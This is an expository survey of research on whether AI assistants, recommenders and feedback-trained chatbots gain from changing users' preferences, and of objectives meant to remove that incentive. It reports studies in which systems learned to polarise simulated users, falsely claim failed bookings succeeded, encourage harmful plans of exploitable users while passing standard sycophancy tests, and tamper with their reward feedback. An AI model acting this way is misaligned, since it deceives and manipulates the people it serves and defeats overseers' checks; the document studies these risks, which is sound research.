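After either question, half of all people prefer a, and the assistant earns 0.80 by serving what they say. If it knew each person's response function, it could ask each one the question that makes them prefer a, if there is one. Three quarters would then prefer a, and it would earn 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90. Knowing the response functions is therefore worth 0.10 to the assistant, although half of these people have no earlier preference that it could have learned.

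The instrumental control incentive still exists too, because its definition doesn't include Θ0. The informed assistant would have earned only 0.70 if the people whose preference depends on the question had formed the preference that the other question produces. It therefore has an incentive to control their preference, even though they had no earlier preference for it to change.

Even if this reply is right, the assistant usually sees only one entry in each person's response function, as with the pitch, and knowing both would not settle which one it should serve. For the half of the population whose preference depends on the question, "what the person wants" has two answers, and the extra 0.10 comes entirely from being free to pick the higher-value one.

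Some decision analysts accept that preferences are constructed and try to help people construct them well, for example by asking in several ways and pointing out contradictions. A person who has chosen one bet but put a higher price on the other can then reconsider. On this view, a good question leaves the person with a preference they would stand by after seeing other ways the question could have been asked. If so, an assistant can't be judged only by how accurately it discovers what people want, because its designers must also decide which ways of forming a preference are acceptable.

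## Whether trained systems act on an incentive to change users

An AI system that could gain by changing what people want may never learn to do so. A causal influence diagram shows what an optimal policy would gain, but training seldom produces an optimal policy. The trained system may fail to exploit some gains and may exploit others that the designers never considered.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A diagram can only help determine whether an incentive is present.

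### What has to happen during training

Suppose designers train the assistant by trial and error and reward it for matching the later preference. The leading question then earns 0.09 more than the neutral one, but the assistant will learn to favour it only under four conditions:

- The question changes the preference. For ordinary questions put to real people, this effect seems to be small.
- The reward reflects the change. A reward that depended on the original preference would favour the neutral question instead.
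- The learning method credits the reward to the question. The reward arrives only after the assistant has served an option, so a method that judged each action by its immediate reward would find no gain in asking any question, leading or neutral.
- The assistant asks leading questions often enough during training to discover that they pay.

How often the assistant must ask the leading question to detect its advantage depends on the size of the gain. Payoffs in the example vary between people with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the assistant already knows what the neutral question earns, it needs about 50 conversations with the leading question before a gain of 0.09 is two standard errors above zero. If the gain were only 0.01, as the health trials would suggest, it would need nearly 4,000. An assistant that asked the leading question once in a thousand conversations would then need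 about four million conversations in total. A popular service could have that many, so the assistant could still discover a weak effect on people, but it would take longer.

### The same reward with different learning methods

Krueger and colleagues built simple tests to find out which learning methods lead an agent to act on an incentive. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. This resembles accepting a worse result today to make a user easier to satisfy tomorrow. The agent's assigned goal is to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

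Agents trained by a standard method almost always defected. Population-based training trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When this was added, large populations often learned to cooperate. No individual agent's learning rule took future rewards into account, but agents that had recently cooperated were earning more when the best were selected, so they were more likely to be copied.

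A Q-learner sometimes failed without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent tends to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperates after having just cooperated, and it credits the later move with the reward that the earlier one earned.

Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this by moving agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that a different agent got the benefit of cooperating. The same technique did not work in their simulation of a news site, where showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who were poorly served visited less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further.

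The simulation's designers acknowledge that it guarantees interests will change, so it is evidence only that the training method affects how much they change. In the simulation, an audience can also become easier to predict because some types of user stop visiting, which changes the average preference without changing any individual's.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies causal influence diagrams to recommenders that plan for future clicks. As with the click-maximising recommender, the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's later interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits this incentive if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

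The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, partisan users become more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing one from the other side. This simplifies a finding about real social media users.

The recommender, trained by Q-learning, developed a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the user had come to prefer more strongly. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user, whom it had no way to polarise, got suitable articles. The same phases appeared with four users who were not included in its training. The recommender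 was therefore using what it learned about users' preferences to decide how to change those preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then recommends only the source that has done best. It earned similar rewards, and they conclude that the recommender learned to polarise people even though other policies would have done about as well. But the alternative also polarises people a little and benefits from it, because a third of its random recommendations to a partisan user, about three per session, come from the opposing side.

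*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender trained for long-term engagement with one trained only for the next click. In the simulation, people with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers scored each recommender's choices by three sets of preferences.

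| Preferences used for scoring | Trained for the next click | Trained for the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Those people had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those people started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The ranking reverses when it is based on people's original preferences, as it did for the leading and neutral questions. The recommender trained for the next click, which had no long-term incentive, also changed people's preferences, though less. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this.

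### Chatbots trained for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved from toy recommenders to language models. They repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also encouraged users who said they wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and agreed with political views, however extreme. The method explored only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, but that was enough to produce these behaviours, so the fourth condition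 was easier to meet than one might expect.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when these users weren't described as gullible. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the behaviour.

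This resembles the earlier example in which an assistant benefits from knowing who is movable, but the chatbot mostly learned whose *ratings* it could win. In the therapy task, users already want to do something harmful and the conversation ends after one reply, so the simulation contains no later preference for the chatbot to change. The advice task comes closer to changing users, since the chatbot's replies made undecided users more likely to act. Those users then gave better ratings because the simulation made the harmful act a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. In the booking task, the chatbot gains by giving the user a false belief.

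All these conversations lasted only one or two turns. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that the incentive exists even in a single step, because reading a post can affect people before they decide whether to like it. Longer conversations should offer more to gain from changing users, as when an assistant can ask several leading questions. But when Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful. The incentive was probably stronger, but their learning method could not exploit it.

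They also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it began to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

More recent studies include larger models and real users, but they measure what models say, how people rate them or how much people use them. They do not compare what people wanted before and after using the models.

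*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. A warm model may therefore reinforce what a user already thinks, although the experiment measured only the model's answers.

If models learn to agree with people because agreement wins approval, the ratings used in training should favour agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three collections of human ratings. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin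 was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Whether the training signal rewards misplaced agreement depends heavily on who gives the ratings and how researchers collect them.

Personalisation had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. But models also agreed more after reading a conversation with a different invented person, so tailoring does not explain the whole effect. The test used fixed models and prewritten messages, so it does not show that the models had learned to agree because agreement changes people, or that their agreement would have changed anyone.

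*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how a model can distort its own training data without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose its better-written replies also tend to promote a brand. Raters choose these replies for their quality, but the data doesn't record why, so a reward model trained on it may also favour the brand. Further training then strengthens this bias, even though the raters never wanted it.

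*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations that risked disempowering the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs or judgements. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is evidence for the second condition, because a system trained on such ratings could learn to produce more of these conversations. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

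*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long randomised trials with real users, seven of eight new models increased engagement, by up to 19.4 per cent on a measure of its depth. Most of the reward came from trained annotators. The developers also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples. The trials show that developers can train chatbots to increase engagement, but they cannot show whether people used the chatbots more because the chatbots suited them better or because their wants had changed.

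| Study | What changed | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Interests, and who stayed in the audience | Simulated |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Preferences | Simulated |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2022 | Preferences | Simulated |
| Williams and colleagues | Feedback, and in some tasks beliefs or actions | Simulated |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | The model's answers | None measured |
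| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The model's answers | Real raters, but invented profiles |
| *Alignment Tampering* | Feedback data | Raters need not change |
| *Who's in Charge?* | No change measured, only ratings | Real |
| Nie and colleagues | Amount of use | Real |

### Whether simulated users settle anything

Every study in the table that reports changed preferences used simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users would change. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, partisans become more partisan because they are programmed to. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) also simulates users, using language models to play people whose profiles evolve in response to recommendations. A sceptic can fairly say that such studies assume the influence they appear to find.

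This objection is right about the first two conditions, that actions change preferences and that the reward reflects this. A simulation has to assume both, but it can still test whether a learning method credits the change to the action and explores enough to find it. The results on these points were not built in. Krueger and colleagues got different behaviour from different learning methods under the same rewards, and Williams and colleagues did not tell the chatbot to treat the 2 per cent differently. The simulations support the claim that if some real people respond as the simulated ones do, ordinary training methods can find and use that response.

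Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback can lead a model to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. This supports the idea that training can produce models that mislead real people, but a mistaken belief about code is very different from a changed preference.

The field evidence on recommenders is mixed. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) cite experiments in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences, so the first condition holds to some extent for real systems. Carroll and colleagues also think it plausible that recommenders learned to promote clickbait and angry posts because these attract engagement, and note that companies have had to deliberately demote such posts. But angry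 posts may also spread because of how people share them and what publishers choose to supply. Outside researchers rarely get access to the systems, and companies have little reason to publish proof of manipulation. Ward and colleagues consider it unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

Randomised trials like Meta's could provide better evidence. After the trial, the company could give both groups the same chatbot and compare what they ask for over the following weeks. A lasting difference would show that the earlier chatbots had changed the users, although they might have changed users' habits or beliefs rather than their preferences.

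### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Calling a system manipulative usually implies more than that it gained by influencing someone. Carroll and colleagues (2023) identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on, each of which can occur without the others.

A system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it. An untrained system could say something highly manipulative by chance, without any incentive to do so.

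Intent requires something like reasoning or planning about how the influence serves the system's objective. One sign of intent would be that the system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence when circumstances change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender gives some evidence of this, since it polarises partisans in whichever direction they lean and leaves the centrist alone. A language model's written reasoning is harder to interpret, because it need not reflect how the model arrives at its reply. When Williams and colleagues asked their chatbots to reason before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This could be a sign of planning or equally a rationalisation of behaviour that training had already rewarded.

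Covertness is how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues classify influence as persuasion when people notice and accept it, and as coercion when they notice it but do not accept it. The assistant's sales pitch might count as persuasion, while a leading question that passes for a neutral one would be covert. Researchers cannot simply ask people whether a system influenced them, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

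Influence harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, so judging harm requires a baseline. Using the person's original preferences as the baseline would count every change as harmful, including one caused by learning something from the news. The alternative is to estimate how their preferences would have changed without the recommender, but "without the recommender" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

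Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like to use a platform, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The two answers may conflict. Bob would have objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist before it happened, but he might well approve afterwards.

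## Objectives meant to keep the reason to ask and remove the reason to change

It is hard to tell afterwards whether a system has manipulated someone, so several researchers have tried to prevent manipulation by removing the system's reason for it. They want an objective under which the diagram has no path from the assistant's action through the preference to the utility. The path through the answer, Q → R → A → U, should remain, so that the assistant still gains by finding out what people want.

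Designers can remove either link in the path Q → Θ1 → U. They can make the payoff depend on the original preference, which replaces Θ1 → U with Θ0 → U, or they can score the assistant in a model where its question has no effect on the preference, which removes Q → Θ1. Both methods change only the objective, so the question still influences real people as much as before.

### Scoring a recommender by the user who arrived

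In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggest a cut of the first kind for the click-maximising recommender. The designers train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. Influenced opinions no longer have an arrow to the utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has such an incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like.

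With the made-up click rates from earlier, a recommender rewarded for actual clicks shows political posts, which earn 0.6 because they agitate people. If the designers instead score every post by how likely the user would be to click it in the calm state they arrived in, apolitical posts score 0.5 and political posts 0.4, so the recommender shows apolitical posts.

This depends on how the designers train the prediction model. Suppose they use ordinary click records. The people in those records who saw political posts were agitated by the time they clicked, so the model learns a click rate of 0.6 for political posts and 0.5 for apolitical ones. The recommender then shows political posts again, although the diagram contains no path from influenced opinions to its reward. Everitt and colleagues warn against this and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if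 it were offered on its own. That leaves much less usable data, because if a typical user sees twenty posts in a session, only the first shows how they respond before the session has affected them.

If the prediction model is good, the scoring rule removes one kind of manipulation, in which the recommender gives up clicks now to make the user click more later. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated did this by showing partisans the other side's articles, which polarised them. Under the new rule, those articles would have scored low when shown and would not have raised later scores.

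A harder problem arises when the preference changes together with something the designers do want to count. Suppose a political post agitates the user and also informs them about a news story, and that being well informed is a legitimate reason to click on more posts. The designers hold the user's mood at its original value but let the user's knowledge vary. In the data, everyone who saw the political post is both agitated and informed, and everyone else is neither. A model in which agitation causes the extra clicks fits these data perfectly, and so does one in which knowledge causes them. Under the second model, holding the mood fixed does not lower the political post's score, so the system still chooses it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) credits Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman with pointing out that a system may systematically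 influence a variable that shares information with its utility, even if it has no incentive to do so.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea to any part of the world that designers would rather leave out of a system's plans. They call such a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for designers to rank them at all. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for the effects that do not pass through the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action, the score of an action a is

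E[U_{a, Z_ā}],

the expected utility if the agent did a but Z turned out as it would have under ā. This is the same sort of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive. There it served to detect the incentive, and here the agent maximises it.

Suppose plain service is the default for the assistant with the free, persuasive pitch. The pitch actually earns 0.75, but under the path-specific objective it earns 0.5, the same as plain service, because the objective holds preferences where plain service would have left them. This removes the assistant's reason to pitch but gives it no reason to refrain, so any small convenience could decide whether it pitches.

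The agent's designers have to estimate what Z would have been. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways of doing so.

| Baseline | Value the designers give to the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What it would be if the agent followed some trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system exists |
| State | What a rule predicts from how the state usually develops | The designers know its natural course |
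| Fixed | What it was at the start | The designers recorded it and expect little change |

The preference model in *Agent Incentives* uses a fixed baseline, which becomes less accurate as preferences drift. If 10 per cent of people switch between a and b each night, only 63 per cent prefer their original option after six nights, and an assistant scored by the original preference would pursue the wrong option for the rest. A state baseline could allow for the drift.

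All three have to be estimated rather than measured. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot in general identify a path-specific effect beyond a single time step. An experimenter can see what a person wants after a conversation, but not what that person would have wanted if the conversation had gone the same way without affecting their preference. The estimate therefore needs further assumptions, which are easiest to justify in a simulation.

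Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in two simulations. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but the agent has to push someone into a river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way. But when the researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short way. They regard this as desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes it did not seek. By the same logic, an assistant that had accidentally changed what someone wants would then serve the new preference.

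The second simulation was the news site of Krueger and colleagues, where showing an article always increases interest in its topic. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender build up their loyalty. All three baselines slowed the change in interests but did not stop it. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Even a recommender that chose articles at random altered people's interests a little, and an accurate one altered them faster because it kept showing people the same topics.

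### Feedback that trains the reward

The same difficulty appears when a system learns its reward function from people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent influencing how people train or update its reward function. In one hypothetical example, an agent that is supposed to learn whether to collect rocks or diamonds finds that it can get more reward by altering its own reward function and avoiding correction. A leading question similarly influences the feedback if the assistant's reward comes from a record of what the person said.

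One remedy is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function. However, this also removes the reason to ask. If the assistant's current record lists a as the person's preference, serving a earns 1 by that record whatever the person might answer, so asking cannot improve the score. The remedy suits a system whose reward function is already right and needs protection, not an assistant that serves a hidden preference.

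Another objective uses a counterfactual reward, which is the reward function that people's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed some default policy. Suppose the default is to ask the neutral question. The assistant is then rewarded for matching what the person would have said in reply, whether or not it asked that question. If it asks the neutral question and serves what the person says, it earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. If it asks the leading question, it earns only about 0.57, assuming that errors in the two answers are independent, because the reply is a poor guide to the neutral answer. Asking nothing earns 0.50. This objective therefore gives the assistant strong reasons to ask and not to lead. However, it also rewards the assistant for serving what people say even when they say it by mistake, and it relies on the designers having chosen a neutral default question.

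Farquhar and colleagues place decoupled approval, a method Jonathan Uesato and others proposed in 2020, in the same family. In this method, the person gives feedback on a different action from the one the agent took, so an action gets no credit for swaying the person's judgement.

The remaining remedy is to learn directly about a latent reward. The agent's objective refers to the reward function people intend, which it cannot observe, and it treats their feedback only as evidence about that function. In this model the agent's actions do not affect the intended reward, so tampering with the feedback would only leave the agent worse informed. The assistance POMDP works this way, and its learning is uninfluenceable in the sense defined by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues. This approach keeps the whole value of asking, but it is vulnerable to errors in the model that connects feedback to the intended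 reward. An assistant that mistakes the leading question for a neutral one will be 90 per cent sure, after hearing "a", that the person originally preferred a, when it should be 64 per cent sure.

According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the proposed remedies for reward tampering all remove causal links, but some base the objective on earlier observations and others on latent variables. The agent can't influence earlier observations because they are in the past, though they may be out of date. A latent variable can be exactly what the designers care about, but the agent can only infer it.

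### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong has also proposed a design, the counterfactual oracle, that does not require imagining what would have happened. The oracle makes predictions, and a random process hides some of them from everyone. When a prediction is hidden, the designers wait for the outcome and score the prediction against it. When people read the prediction, the oracle receives a constant reward. Because the oracle can influence people only when its reward is fixed, it cannot increase its reward by influencing them.

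Suppose an oracle has evidence that a person prefers b with probability 0.6 and a with probability 0.4. If it announces "this person will want a", there is a 0.5 probability that a preference for b will switch to a, while announcing b doesn't change the preference. An oracle scored on predictions that people read would announce a, because it would be right with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for b. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on predictions that nobody reads, so it would predict b, which is right with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for a.

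Designers can score the hidden cases without a model of the uninfluenced person, because those cases actually happen. This avoids the trouble with mood and knowledge, which came from predicting a combination that nobody had observed. But only the hidden cases provide training, so if one prediction in a hundred is hidden, the designers need a hundred times as many predictions. A question also can't be hidden from the person who has to answer it. The design therefore suits a system that predicts preferences from existing evidence. An assistant that needs to ask would have to use questions that someone else had fixed in advance.

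### A model in which preferences change

So far the original preference, or some estimate of it, has served as the standard. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues ask whether it should. The paper opens with an example in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Serving her original preference means overruling what she now says she wants.

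They represent such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has a set of outside states s, a set of actions a, and a set of cognitive states θ, which include anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both. An ordinary decision process would have a single reward function and so a single standard for the best policy. Here the designers must supply the standard, as a function U of the whole course of events.

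Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes people's cognitive states develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects, as Carey's impact incentive does. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for acting randomly. Such a system gains no reward from changing anyone's preferences, but it may change them anyway.

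### Looking further ahead or less far

The 2024 paper finds that the length of a system's time horizon can have opposing effects, so training a system to care only about the near future may not remove the incentive to change a preference.

A short horizon can prevent a system from learning some kinds of influence, since a system that plans two steps ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes ten. It can also make influence yield a lower total reward than the alternative. Suppose the leading question carries a penalty 0.12 larger than the neutral one, but its effect on the preference lasts. With a single service to follow, the leading question yields 0.81 − 0.12 = 0.69 and the neutral question yields 0.72. With two services, the leading question yields more, 1.50 against 1.44. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for problems with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that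 cannot be undone. If the person's real-time rewards are higher on average after the change than they could ever be without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change.

But a short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but later makes users distrust the site, so a recommender is rewarded for avoiding it only if its horizon is long enough to include the effects of that distrust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Longer horizons could also make it worthwhile to build up addictive habits, which take longer to produce rewards.

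An extremely short-sighted assistant also loses its reason to ask, since a question brings no reward until the assistant serves an option. MONA could restore that reason if its overseer foresees the benefit of useful questions and approves of them.

### Eight standards compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards on small examples. One is Bob and the conspiracy content. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system can motivate him to become one, but he will hate the life once he has it. In a third, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want to do now but will be glad she did once she feels energetic. The table shows what the best policy does under each standard, starting from the person's original state.

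| Standard | Preferences that judge each step | Turns Bob? | Pushes Derek? | Nudges Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Yes |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | No | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes | No |
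| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system may not alter their course | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | No |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, none of which may do worse than under inaction | No | No | No |

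Real-time and final reward keep the arrow from the later preference to the utility, so the system gains by changing Bob's preferences. Derek's case is a harder problem for the proposals above. Scoring by his initial preferences, or by those he would have had without the system, removes any gain from changing his preferences. The best policy still changes them, because living the life he wants makes him come to hate it.

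The constrained standard and ParetoUD avoid every bad outcome in the table by doing nothing. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every preference the person could come to have. It also rules out a policy if another that meets this requirement is better according to one of those preferences and worse according to none. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is often the only policy left. They conclude that every standard they compared either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical.

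However, ParetoUD sometimes permits an assistant to change a person's preference. Suppose the assistant knows that someone prefers b and can certainly be led to prefer a, and that inaction means serving nothing, which is worth 0. Leading the person to prefer a and then serving it is worth 1 by the later preference and 0 by the original one. That is no worse than inaction by either preference, and nothing else does better by the later one, so ParetoUD permits it. If an unwanted option is instead worth −0.1, serving a is worse than inaction by the original preference, and serving b is worse than inaction by the later one. ParetoUD then rules out both, so an assistant that cannot randomise must serve nothing. What ParetoUD permits therefore depends on how bad a mismatch is compared with no service.

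These examples prove that each standard can fail, but they don't show how often it would. In the running example, the assistant can ask a neutral question that changes nobody, and it would choose that question under both initial reward and the constrained standard. The conflict becomes severe when the only useful actions also change people.

### Influence without an incentive

People's preferences may change just as much under all the designs that cut a path. If every post available to a recommender makes people angrier, its users will get angrier whichever it chooses. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is what they call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but say that stability is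 an empirical matter of degree and seems hard to prove. Stability fails, for example, if the content that most interests a user would also radicalise them.

One argument for this approach is that an assistant with no incentive to change preferences has no use for knowing whose preferences it can change. This knowledge had no value to the assistant when outcomes were judged by the original preference. Its influence should therefore be less well targeted, and better information about people's weaknesses should not make that influence worse. This seems to help where influence takes skill, such as when a system has to find the few users who will respond. It helps little where almost any action changes preferences, as in the simulated news site.

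Designers who are not satisfied with this can use the constrained standard, which forbids the change itself. A strict constraint may also forbid asking. In an earlier example, even a balanced question changed the preference of 5 per cent of people, who came to prefer an option they had named by mistake. A strict constraint rules that question out, and the assistant's score by people's original preferences falls from 0.72 to 0.50. With a looser constraint, someone would have to decide how much change is acceptable.

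### Measuring the original preference

An objective based on Θ0 needs an estimate of Θ0, which designers usually get by asking. If their question leads people from b to a, the designers will record a as the original preference, and the objective will reward the assistant for serving it. Farquhar and colleagues note that their method can handle a delicate state the agent cannot observe, provided the designer knows it, but the designer usually doesn't know a hidden preference either. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the reward functions and the way they change are known. They suggest that designers could learn both by studying many people, if people in the same cognitive state evaluate things alike.

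The estimate doesn't have to be accurate for each person, though. Suppose the designers score the assistant by last month's order, which the assistant can't see and which matches the original preference 80 per cent of the time. An assistant that serves what people say then scores 0.59 after a neutral question and 0.54 after a leading one, compared with 0.50 if it asks nothing. Random errors in the record reduce the differences between these scores but don't change their order. It matters more that the assistant's actions can't affect the record, so evidence from before the conversation is preferable to anything the assistant collects itself.

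This reply does not help when the person had no preference before being asked, because their behaviour last month may then contain nothing relevant. Someone buying a first car may be in this position.

### What the answer still rewards

When the assistant is scored by the person's original preference, the path Q → Θ1 → R → A → U remains, so the assistant still has an incentive to keep Θ1 close to Θ0 until the person has answered. This gives it a reason to avoid the leading question, but also to shield people from influences such as the friend's recommendation.

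Cutting the path at its other end removes this incentive too. A path-specific objective that treats Θ1 as delicate and the neutral question as the default evaluates both the imagined answer and the payoff as if the preference had stayed where the neutral question would leave it. The assistant then has no reason to shield anybody from a friend's advice. But the leading question now scores 0.72, the same as the neutral one, because the people in the model answer it as if it had not moved them. If the leading question were slightly quicker, the assistant would ask it, even though its actual score by people's original preferences would be only 0.60.

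So the reason to protect the preference and the reason to ask honestly come from the same path, and a design that removes one removes the other. Keeping the path seems better for an assistant that asks a question and serves an option within a few minutes, since it has little opportunity to isolate anyone. The incentive to keep a person as they were looks more worrying in an assistant that advises them for years and always judges itself by what they first wanted. Designers could also cut Q → Θ1 and separately restrict the assistant to questions they have tested, but they would then be relying on the restriction, rather than the incentive, to keep its questions honest.

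### Changes people would welcome

Some of the best things an assistant could do would change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a teaching system or a therapy chatbot. They describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a chatbot first learns his preferences. If the chatbot maximises reward according to those initial preferences, it will keep encouraging the patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own.

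Natural shifts reward partly answers this objection because it lets the standard develop as Charlie would have without the chatbot. But it gives the chatbot no credit for helping him improve on that. A privileged standard, such as the preferences he would have if he were well, does give that credit, but someone has to decide what being well means for him. Diana's problem has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so any rule based only on that structure must lead to influencing both of them or neither.

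Another possibility is to ask people which changes they would accept. Someone might want to like vegetables more and welcome an assistant's help. A DR-MDP can't directly represent this wish, because its reward functions evaluate external events and not changes in cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding such preferences about preferences. An objective could then count an influenced preference only if the person had agreed to the influence beforehand. But the assistant would have to ask for that agreement, and if agreement lets it get more reward, it has an incentive to word the request so that people say yes.
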